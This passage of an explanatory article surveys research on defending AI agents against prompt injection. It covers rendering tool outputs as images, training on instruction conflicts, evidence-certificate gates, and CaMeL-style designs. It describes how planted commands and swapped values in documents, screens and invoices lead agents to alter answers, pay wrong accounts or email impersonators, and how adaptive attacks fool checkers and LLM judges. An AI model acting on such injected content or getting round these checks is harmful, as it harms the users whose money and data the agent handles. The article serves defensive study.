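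Zhang and colleagues also compared Pictionary with other defences, using three fixed attacks in user-uploaded documents. With GPT-5.4 mini, the pooled attack success rate was 82.1% with no defence, 32.1% with DataFilter, which rewrites documents to remove injected instructions, and 3.6% with Pictionary. Nobody had tuned the attacks to each defence, so the comparison can't show which would hold up best against a determined attacker.

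### What the pictures cost

The researchers measured how much the method reduced performance on ordinary tasks, using two harder benchmarks without any attacks. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for a phone company and an airline. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix real software problems by editing the code.

| Model | τ²-Bench, text | τ²-Bench, pictures | SWE-bench, text | SWE-bench, pictures |
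|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.2% | 85.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.4% | 48.3% | 66.0% | 57.0% |

Rendering tool outputs as images barely lowered performance on customer service tasks, but two models lost 9 to 10 points on software tasks. To edit code, the agent has to quote the existing text exactly, so one missing underscore makes the edit fail. With images, the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's edits that failed because the quoted text wasn't in the file rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Kimi-K2.6's share rose from 3.8% to 14.5%, yet it solved just as many tasks, perhaps because an agent can retry a failed edit.

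Unlike a failed edit, a misread number produces no error message. In images of AgentDojo's tool outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly transcribed 99.4% of the words, but only 92.7% of the items that contained a digit, an @ sign or a web address. Many of the errors were in long strings of digits, where models miscounted zeros or repeated part of the number. An agent that reads account numbers from images could therefore send a payment to the wrong person even without an attacker.

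Misreading also makes the defence look slightly better than it is. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent gets the details right, so a transfer to a misread version of the attacker's account number counts as a failure. Most of the protection remained when Zhang and colleagues included attempts with wrong details, although the attack success rate with images rose from 41.5% to 47.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 7.7% to 12.3% for GPT-5.4 mini.

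Images also cost more to process than text. On the GPT models, one page as an image uses about 700 tokens, while a typical τ²-Bench tool output uses roughly 60 as text. The total bill rose by only between 26% and 55%, because the system prompt and tool descriptions stayed the same.

### Reading a command without following it

Pictionary would be much less useful if it worked only by making text hard to read. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, using 191 documents and six models. Each document contained a planted command to add a line to the answer, change its format or replace it altogether.

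When commands appeared in images, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite carried out only 37.78% of those to add a line and 57.78% of those to change the format, although it identified more than 90% of them. It carried out every one when the user's message gave permission to follow the document's instruction. The model could read the commands, so its lower compliance without permission had a cause other than legibility.

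The protection depended heavily on the injected command. Page images made the first two kinds of attack succeed less often against all six models, and the share of cases in which GPT-5-nano added a line fell from 77.95% to zero. But Qwen3-VL-8B still replaced its answer 77.96% of the time with images, compared with 98.73% with text.

Clearer images also restored some of the injected commands' effect. When Liu and colleagues increased the font size from 20 to 32, the rate at which Qwen3-VL-8B followed the replacement command rose by more than 25 percentage points. The coarsest images were safer but lowered the model's score on ordinary questions from 48.72 to 42.21. A developer who enlarges the text so that the model can read account numbers may therefore weaken the defence.

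Letting the attacker try up to eight versions of a command removed most of the remaining benefit of rendering outputs as images for some models. For commands to add a line, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap between text and images shrank from 37.37 points to 3.33. GPT-5-nano kept a significant gap.

The researchers also stopped the rest of Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to the place where the command appeared. This cut the success rate of the command to add a line from 90.63% to zero when it was in text, but only from 53.13% to 46.88% when it was in an image. The image version failed only when they blocked the whole page. The image encoder seems to spread information about the command across the page, so masking just the words in the encoded image would not be enough.

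### How training could close the gap

If models prefer text because of their training, different training could remove the preference. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that training contributes by comparing models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. For Qwen3.5-9B, attack success rose after instruction tuning from 2.4% to 69.0% with text, but only from zero to 4.8% with images. However, InternVL3.5-38B already had rates of 50.0% with text and 2.4% with images before instruction tuning, so that stage can't be the whole explanation.

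The researchers then trained three open-weight models on 12,379 harmless instructions printed in images. The training included no attacks, but the success rate of image attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. The researchers didn't train comparison models on the same instructions as text, so part of the rise may have occurred because the models became more likely to follow any instruction. Developers who train models to operate computers from screenshots could weaken Pictionary in the same way without meaning to.

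Zhang and colleagues' examples only taught the model to obey the image. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, got the opposite result by including conflicts in the training. In half of their 7,192 examples, the user's request broke a rule in the system prompt, and training rewarded the model for following the rule. They trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on a mixture of text and image requests. On a test of harmful requests printed in images, the attack success rate fell from 27.97% to zero, although a safety prompt alone had already reduced it to 13.81%.

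The two approaches may not combine well, though neither paper tests this. Sansoterra and colleagues told the model to treat instructions in images as part of the user's input, which ranks above tool outputs. A model trained this way might refuse more harmful requests but also give more authority to the tool outputs that Pictionary renders as images.

### Attacks that begin as images

Pictionary converts tool outputs to images, so it gives no protection when the attacker's words are already in an image, such as a screenshot or scanned receipt. It would not have stopped the attacks on Gemini CLI or Comet, and it would not protect the screenshot-reading agents in VPI-Bench.

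Rendering tool output as an image also leaves any false information in it intact. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) reports that when text and an image disagree about a fact, models favor the text largely because it contains stronger evidence. An image can therefore still mislead a model about facts even if the model is unlikely to follow instructions in it.

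Other experiments have treated images as the more dangerous format. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič found that models refused harmful requests less often when the requests were printed in images. But those images contained the user's own request, whereas with Pictionary, an instruction in an image competes with the user's typed request. Zhang and colleagues argue that models are less likely to refuse requests they read in images, and also less likely to obey them. If so, a model could fail to refuse a harmful request in an image, yet still follow a typed instruction over one in an image.

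Even harmful requests don't always get more compliance as images than as text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) tested four models on 1,000 such requests in both formats. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% as text and at most 7.7% as images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 46.6% and 21.6%. Qwen3-VL-4B complied at almost the same rate in both formats, with 48.9% as text and 48.2% as images.

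Text usually has more authority than images, but there are exceptions. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested attacks that push a model towards a chosen wrong answer about audio and video. On one benchmark, text shown in the picture worked better than text in the prompt against two Gemini models. One of them was a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the model that Pictionary barely protected from adapted attacks. A developer would therefore have to test their particular model before relying on images to weaken injected instructions.

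### What an OCR tool might undo

An OCR tool turns words in an image into ordinary text, which is the reverse of what Pictionary does. If models give text more authority than images, an instruction printed on a receipt might become more dangerous when an agent reads it with an OCR tool. No experiment described here has tested this.

The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same documents in three forms. They counted how often it followed injected instructions to add a line or change the answer's format.

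| Form of the document | Commands carried out |
|---|---|
| Page images | 1.11% |
| OCR transcripts of those images | 41.80% |
| Original text | 70.96% |

Converting the images back to text restored much of the injected commands' effectiveness, despite errors in the transcripts. The test used one small model and 89 documents, and it replaced the page image with the transcript. An agent would often have both, and it would receive the transcript as a tool output, which many models have learned to rank below the user's request. Either difference could make the effect smaller.

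Pictionary's rule of converting every tool output would also apply to OCR transcripts. The harness would turn the photographed receipt into text and then draw that text as a new image. The print would be cleaner than the original receipt's, and a planted instruction would again be in an image, where it has less influence on the model. But the price of 12.80 would have to be read correctly twice, first by the OCR tool and then by the model.

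## Requiring evidence before an action

Pictionary makes a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but an agent can do harm without obeying one. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a builder's invoice that lists someone else's bank account. If the agent treats the account as the builder's, it will pay a stranger while following the user's request. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes that the harness should hold back a tool call like this payment until programs other than the model have confirmed the facts the call depends on.

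### False beliefs that authorise actions

Zhang and colleagues call a fact action-critical if changing it alone would change whether the agent should go ahead, ask or stop. The payee on an invoice can be action-critical, because a model that gets it wrong can miss the reason to refuse the payment. Adding a dog to the description of a holiday photograph, by contrast, probably does no harm.

The harmful case is called hallucination-to-action conversion. It happens when an unsupported claim by the model takes the place of a fact that an action requires, and so changes what the agent does. A claim is unsupported if it is false, if nothing backs it, or if its only backing is content that an attacker could have written. An account number on an invoice may therefore be correct and still be unsupported.

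An agent can make the same wrong payment because it misread a document or because someone planted false information in it. A filter that looks for planted instructions will catch neither error, since neither involves an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that agents can mistake an attacker's data for trusted data without obeying any command. These attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that held the success rate of planted instructions to 0.7% or less. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term "judgment manipulation" for a related problem, in which content sways an agent's decision because the agent must read it to decide.

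Some recent models still make this kind of mistake. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) gave ten difficult tasks to two Claude models with their standard safety filters on. Claude Sonnet 5 failed two, both because of an email from a lookalike address. It sent a sales report to the impersonator instead of the colleague. Claude Opus 5 completed all ten safely.

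### What the gate checks

Zhang and colleagues separate proposing an action from permitting it:

1. The model reads the request and the page, then proposes an action, such as sending an email.
2. The harness looks up the schema for that kind of action, which is a list of the facts that must hold before it can run.
3. Separate checkers examine the original page or document and issue certificates for the facts they can confirm.
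4. A gate, which is a fixed rule with no language model in it, compares the certificates with the list. It allows the action, asks the user or blocks it.

One of the three checkers runs OCR on the image. Another reads the page's structure, which is the browser's internal record of its elements and text. The third reads accessibility data, the descriptions of buttons and labels that browsers provide for screen readers. All three are conventional programs, and together they take less than 200 milliseconds per task.

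A certificate records a fact's type, value, place on the page and source, along with the checker that issued the certificate, the checker's confidence, the time and a trust label. An OCR certificate might contain the words "Pay Vendor A", a confidence of 0.93 and a label marking the words as untrusted text from an image. This certificate is evidence that the words are on the page, but it doesn't authorize anyone to pay Vendor A.

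The model's own statements never count as certificates. When the model could certify its own claims in a replay of recorded tasks, every unsafe action ran.

The five schemas cover clicking, typing, opening a web address, sending a message and extracting data from a document. Each lists three or four facts that the action requires. For a click, an element with the right label must exist at those coordinates, the label must fit the user's task, and the element must come from a safe source.

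The gate allows an action only if an acceptable certificate covers every fact on the list. If the evidence is incomplete but the user could undo the action, the gate prompts the user. If the evidence contradicts the action, or a fact lacks a required trusted source, the gate blocks the action. If even one checker reports that a source is untrusted, the gate treats it as untrusted.

### An email about an invoice

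Suppose Ana asks her agent to email the total of an invoice to Tom, her accountant, and attach the file. The invoice shows a total of 4,180 euros and an email address for queries, which the model mistakes for Tom's.

| Fact | Evidence that would settle it | Is a correct reading of the invoice enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The address is Tom's | Ana's contact list | No |
| Ana wants this content sent | Her request | No |
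| The agent may attach this file | Her request or a company rule | No |
| The invoice total is 4,180 euros | The figure in the invoice's total field | Yes |

The first three facts come from the schema for sending email. The last belongs to data extraction, where the value only has to appear in the stated place.

Even if OCR read the address for queries perfectly, it would be the wrong kind of evidence, because whoever wrote the invoice chose that address. Its certificate would have an untrusted label, so the gate would block the email without having to determine whether the line was a trick or an ordinary part of the invoice. If the model then took Tom's address from the contact list, the gate could allow the email.

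Ana asked for the total shown on the invoice, so the agent only has to read it correctly. If she had asked the agent to pay the invoice, it would need evidence from outside the invoice for both the amount and the payee, such as an order she had already approved.

### How the errors add up

The gate can wrongly allow an action in three ways. The schema might omit a fact that mattered, a software fault might let the action bypass the gate, or a checker might certify a fact that has no support. If *U* is the set of unsupported facts on the action's list, Zhang and colleagues show that

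*P*(wrongly allowed) ≤ *δ*<sub>schema</sub> + *δ*<sub>impl</sub> + Σ<sub>*p* ∈ *U*</sub> *ε*<sub>*p*</sub>

where *δ*<sub>schema</sub> is the chance of a schema omission, *δ*<sub>impl</sub> the chance of an implementation fault and *ε*<sub>*p*</sub> the chance of a false certificate for the fact *p*.

The terms add because an action can be wrongly allowed only if at least one of these failures occurs. The chance of that is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the failures tend to occur together.

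Suppose the model proposes the wrong address for Tom and also picks the wrong file. If we assume, for illustration, a 1% chance of a schema omission, a 0.1% chance of an implementation fault, a 0.5% chance of a false certificate for the address and a 2% chance of one for the file, the bound is their sum, 3.6%.

The true limit is lower. The gate requires a certificate for every fact on the list, so both the address and the file would need false certificates. The chance of that is at most 0.5%, the smaller of the two values, which lowers the limit to 1.6%.

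It is harder to know what values to put into the bound. An attacker chooses the page the checker reads, and a checker that errs on 0.5% of ordinary pages may err every time on a page designed to fool it. The bound would then exceed 100% and offer no protection. Measurements of *ε*<sub>*p*</sub> therefore hold only for the kinds of page the researchers tested.

### What the tests measured

The strongest evidence comes from two tests in which the checkers had to extract the certificates themselves.

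| Test | Unsafe tasks | Unsafe actions that ran | Upper bound | Harmless tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 end-to-end tasks | 140 | 0 | 2.67% | 60 of 60 |
| 120 browser tasks | 85 | 0 | 4.3% | 30 of 35 |

The upper bounds are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals. For a test with no failures in *n* attempts, the method that Zhang and colleagues use gives a bound of about 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). *n* counts only the unsafe tasks, because the gate has nothing to stop in a harmless one. The calculation assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of those an agent would meet, but the researchers invented them.

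Half of the unsafe end-to-end tasks contained planted instructions, and half relied on false beliefs. When the gate used only one checker, 40% of the false-belief attacks got through, but none did when it used all three. Of 1,500 adversarial attempts aimed at the checkers themselves, 15% got past the gate at first. After the researchers strengthened the checkers, none of 1,700 attempts did (upper bound 0.22%).

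The largest experiment is a much weaker test of the whole system because the researchers assumed that the certificates given to the gate were correct. They replayed 7,488 recorded tasks, 4,805 of them unsafe. No unsafe action ran, and the gate allowed every harmless one. This confirms that the rule works as written, but it can't show how often a checker would have supplied a false certificate.

An audit of 500 of these tasks traced individual claims from the model's reasoning to its action. It found 1,103 unsupported claims about facts the action depended on.

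| Agent | Unsupported claims that reached unsafe execution |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% |
| Safety prompt only | 49.6% |
| Gate | 0% |

In the replay, the undefended agent ran every unsafe action in the data, so the 100% seems to reflect a comparison in which nothing could stop a bad proposal. It doesn't mean that models believe everything they read. The 49.6% is more useful because it shows that a safety prompt stopped only about half of these claims. The gate's result of zero also comes from recorded tasks, so it adds little to the two tests with working checkers.

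In the full replay, the safety prompt let through 50.96% of the unsafe actions that came from planted instructions and 85.70% of the others. This fits the argument that warnings about instructions do little against false beliefs. But all 1,000 tasks in the second group came from one benchmark, SafeToolBench, which may account for some of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the gate with a language model. GPT-5.4, asked to judge whether each action was safe, allowed 99.25% of the unsafe ones. The best of four improved versions still allowed 79.27% of the unsafe actions and only 71.43% of the harmless ones. The gate received labels indicating which sources to trust, while the language models had to infer this from text.

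### When the checkers are wrong together

Checkers can make the same mistake, as the vision-language models did when they agreed on wrong readings of misspelt words. If two checkers each certify a false fact 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will certify it 1% of the time. If the same smudges mislead both, they could both certify it as much as 10% of the time.

An attacker may also control several sources at once, because whoever writes a web page controls its visible text, structure and accessibility data. When Zhang and colleagues attacked two checkers together before improving them, all 100 attempts passed the gate. Against improved checkers, 300 combined attempts failed. The number of checkers therefore matters less than how hard each is to fool and whether the evidence rests on something the attacker can't write. Zhang and colleagues rely on the user's request, the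 browser's own record of which site it is visiting, and lists of approved sites kept outside the page.

Schemas need expert review. For 12 further tools, experts had identified 50 facts that the schemas should contain. GPT-5.4's first drafts included 46% of them, or 88% when the researchers accepted looser matches. Testing and repair raised the looser figure to 96%, and expert sign-off, which took less than a minute per tool, raised it to 100%. This score measures only how well the schemas matched the experts' list, so it doesn't account for any facts the experts overlooked.

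The gate can also interfere with harmless actions. In the browser test, it sent five of the 35 harmless actions to the user because it could not verify the site, which may be often enough for users to stop reading the requests. If Ana hired a new accountant who was not yet in her contacts, the gate would block a legitimate email.

In six of Zhang and colleagues' test tasks, the user's own request named a plausible but unapproved website. The gate blocked all six actions, while a language-model judge allowed four because the user had asked for them. Zhang and colleagues count those four as unsafe, but it isn't always obvious which decision is the mistake. For example, a customer whose electricity company had just changed its billing site might want the action allowed.

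### How CaMeL tracks where values came from

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, controls actions by recording the origin of every value an agent uses. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted content and extracts values for the plan. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, a policy checks those labels and allows or refuses the call.

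In one example, the plan reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. An instruction planted in the channel can't add a step, because the privileged model never reads the messages. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but that address would be labeled as coming from the channel, and a policy could block messages to addresses from untrusted sources.

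*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a similar share of tasks. AgentDojo suits CaMeL's design unusually well because, according to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on AgentDyn's own tasks, which all require such changes.

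CaMeL also checks only when a tool is about to run. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. This check can reject, for instance, a plan that shuts off a computer without first getting approval. When a plan fails, the planner receives the sequence of steps that caused the failure and can try again.

CaMeL and the certificate gate would both stop Ana's email to the address on the invoice. They differ when a value comes from a trusted source but is wrong. If an OCR tool misreads a price in one of Ana's own trusted documents, the label still correctly shows where the price came from, so a policy based on origins would not block the email. A certificate gate could catch the error if its schema covered the price and its checkers read it correctly. CaMeL has the advantage of following every value through the plan, including values that the program calculates from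 others, while a schema protects only the facts on its list. CaMeL's labels for permitted readers can also keep private data from reaching the wrong person.

### Versions for agents that see screens

CaMeL's policies work best for tools whose arguments have a clear meaning, such as the recipient of an email. An agent that operates a computer clicks at coordinates, and the same click could open a file or delete it, depending on what is at that position. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design by having the planner write a complete plan before any model looks at the screen. The plan contains branches for what might appear. As it runs, a quarantined vision-language model answers questions about the screen, such as whether a cookie notice is visible.

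These plans averaged 41.1 tool calls, compared with 4.9 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On 109 tasks chosen based on Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance without the defence, the system completed 28.4% with a single plan and 56.9% when any of five plans could succeed.

No planted instruction can add an action to such a plan. But a false answer from the vision-language model can still send the agent down a wrong branch that was already in the plan, perhaps to a malicious website. This is the same kind of failure as the wrong payee. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies and instead tried two forms of cross-checking, comparing the screen with the page's structure and consulting a second model. Attacks got past both, so extra checkers may not prevent this kind of failure.

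In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) let the agent see the page but cover the parts that outsiders could have written. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a covered part and receive only a fixed type of answer, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. A yes or no answer can't contain an instruction, but it can be false. The researchers call false values a known limitation and suggest adding policies or user confirmation for sensitive actions.

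Seip and colleagues built SA-CUA, a system that comes closer to requiring evidence. It also covers untrusted parts of the screen, and its planner can't act on a value from them until the value passes a check. A component that hasn't seen the value first works out what to expect, using only trusted sources, and a fixed rule then compares the two. For example, the system checks a colleague's email address against the user's contact book, so a lookalike address fails. An attacker can make the check fail but can't get a chosen value through it. The researchers don't use a second language model to judge whether a value looks right, because the value could contain text written to persuade that model to accept it.

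*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) limits what a value from untrusted content can do instead of checking whether it is true. At each step, the model writes a short program that fixes which questions it will ask about the content and how it may use the answers, before it gets any of them. If a shopkeeper wants a customer's review copied into a product description, the review supplies the text for that field and can't redirect the agent to another field, but what the review says could still be false.

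The table shows the share of tasks each system completed. The SA-CUA rows use Qwen3.8-27B, and the Secure-CUA row averages three other models.

| Test | Undefended agent | New system | CaMeL for screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-CUA, 400 ordinary web tasks | 55.12% | 53.55% | 13.17% |
| SA-CUA, 99 ordinary web tasks | 90.9% | 50.5% | 9.1% |
| SA-CUA, 36 ordinary computer tasks | 58.3% | 30.6% | 8.3% |
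| SA-CUA, 78 tasks with a swapped value | 53.4% | 50.9% | 18.8% |

In the last row, attackers replaced a value the task needed, such as a recipient's address, with another of the same type. Against the undefended agent, they succeeded at least once in three runs on 43.6% of the 78 tasks. They succeeded on none of the tasks against SA-CUA or the screen version of CaMeL, though by the formula above the true rate could be as high as 4.7%. The results in the Secure-CUA row involve no attacks. Choudhary and colleagues instead use a proof to argue that Secure-CUA is secure, and the proof assumes that someone has correctly labelled everything an attacker could write.

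Secure-CUA only slightly reduced the amount of ordinary work the agent completed, while SA-CUA reduced it by almost half. The tests used different tasks and models, but part of the difference probably comes from the systems' requirements, since it is easier to confine a value to one field than to find independent evidence that it is right. SA-CUA also used 4.2 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, even when the provider stored repeated text. Secure-CUA used 10.3% more tokens but took about three times as long.

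Several of the ordinary tasks that SA-CUA failed required information that no trusted source could confirm. Seip and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition. Often only the seller's description mentions the condition, so the agent would have to trust the seller, ask the user or decline to buy the laptop.
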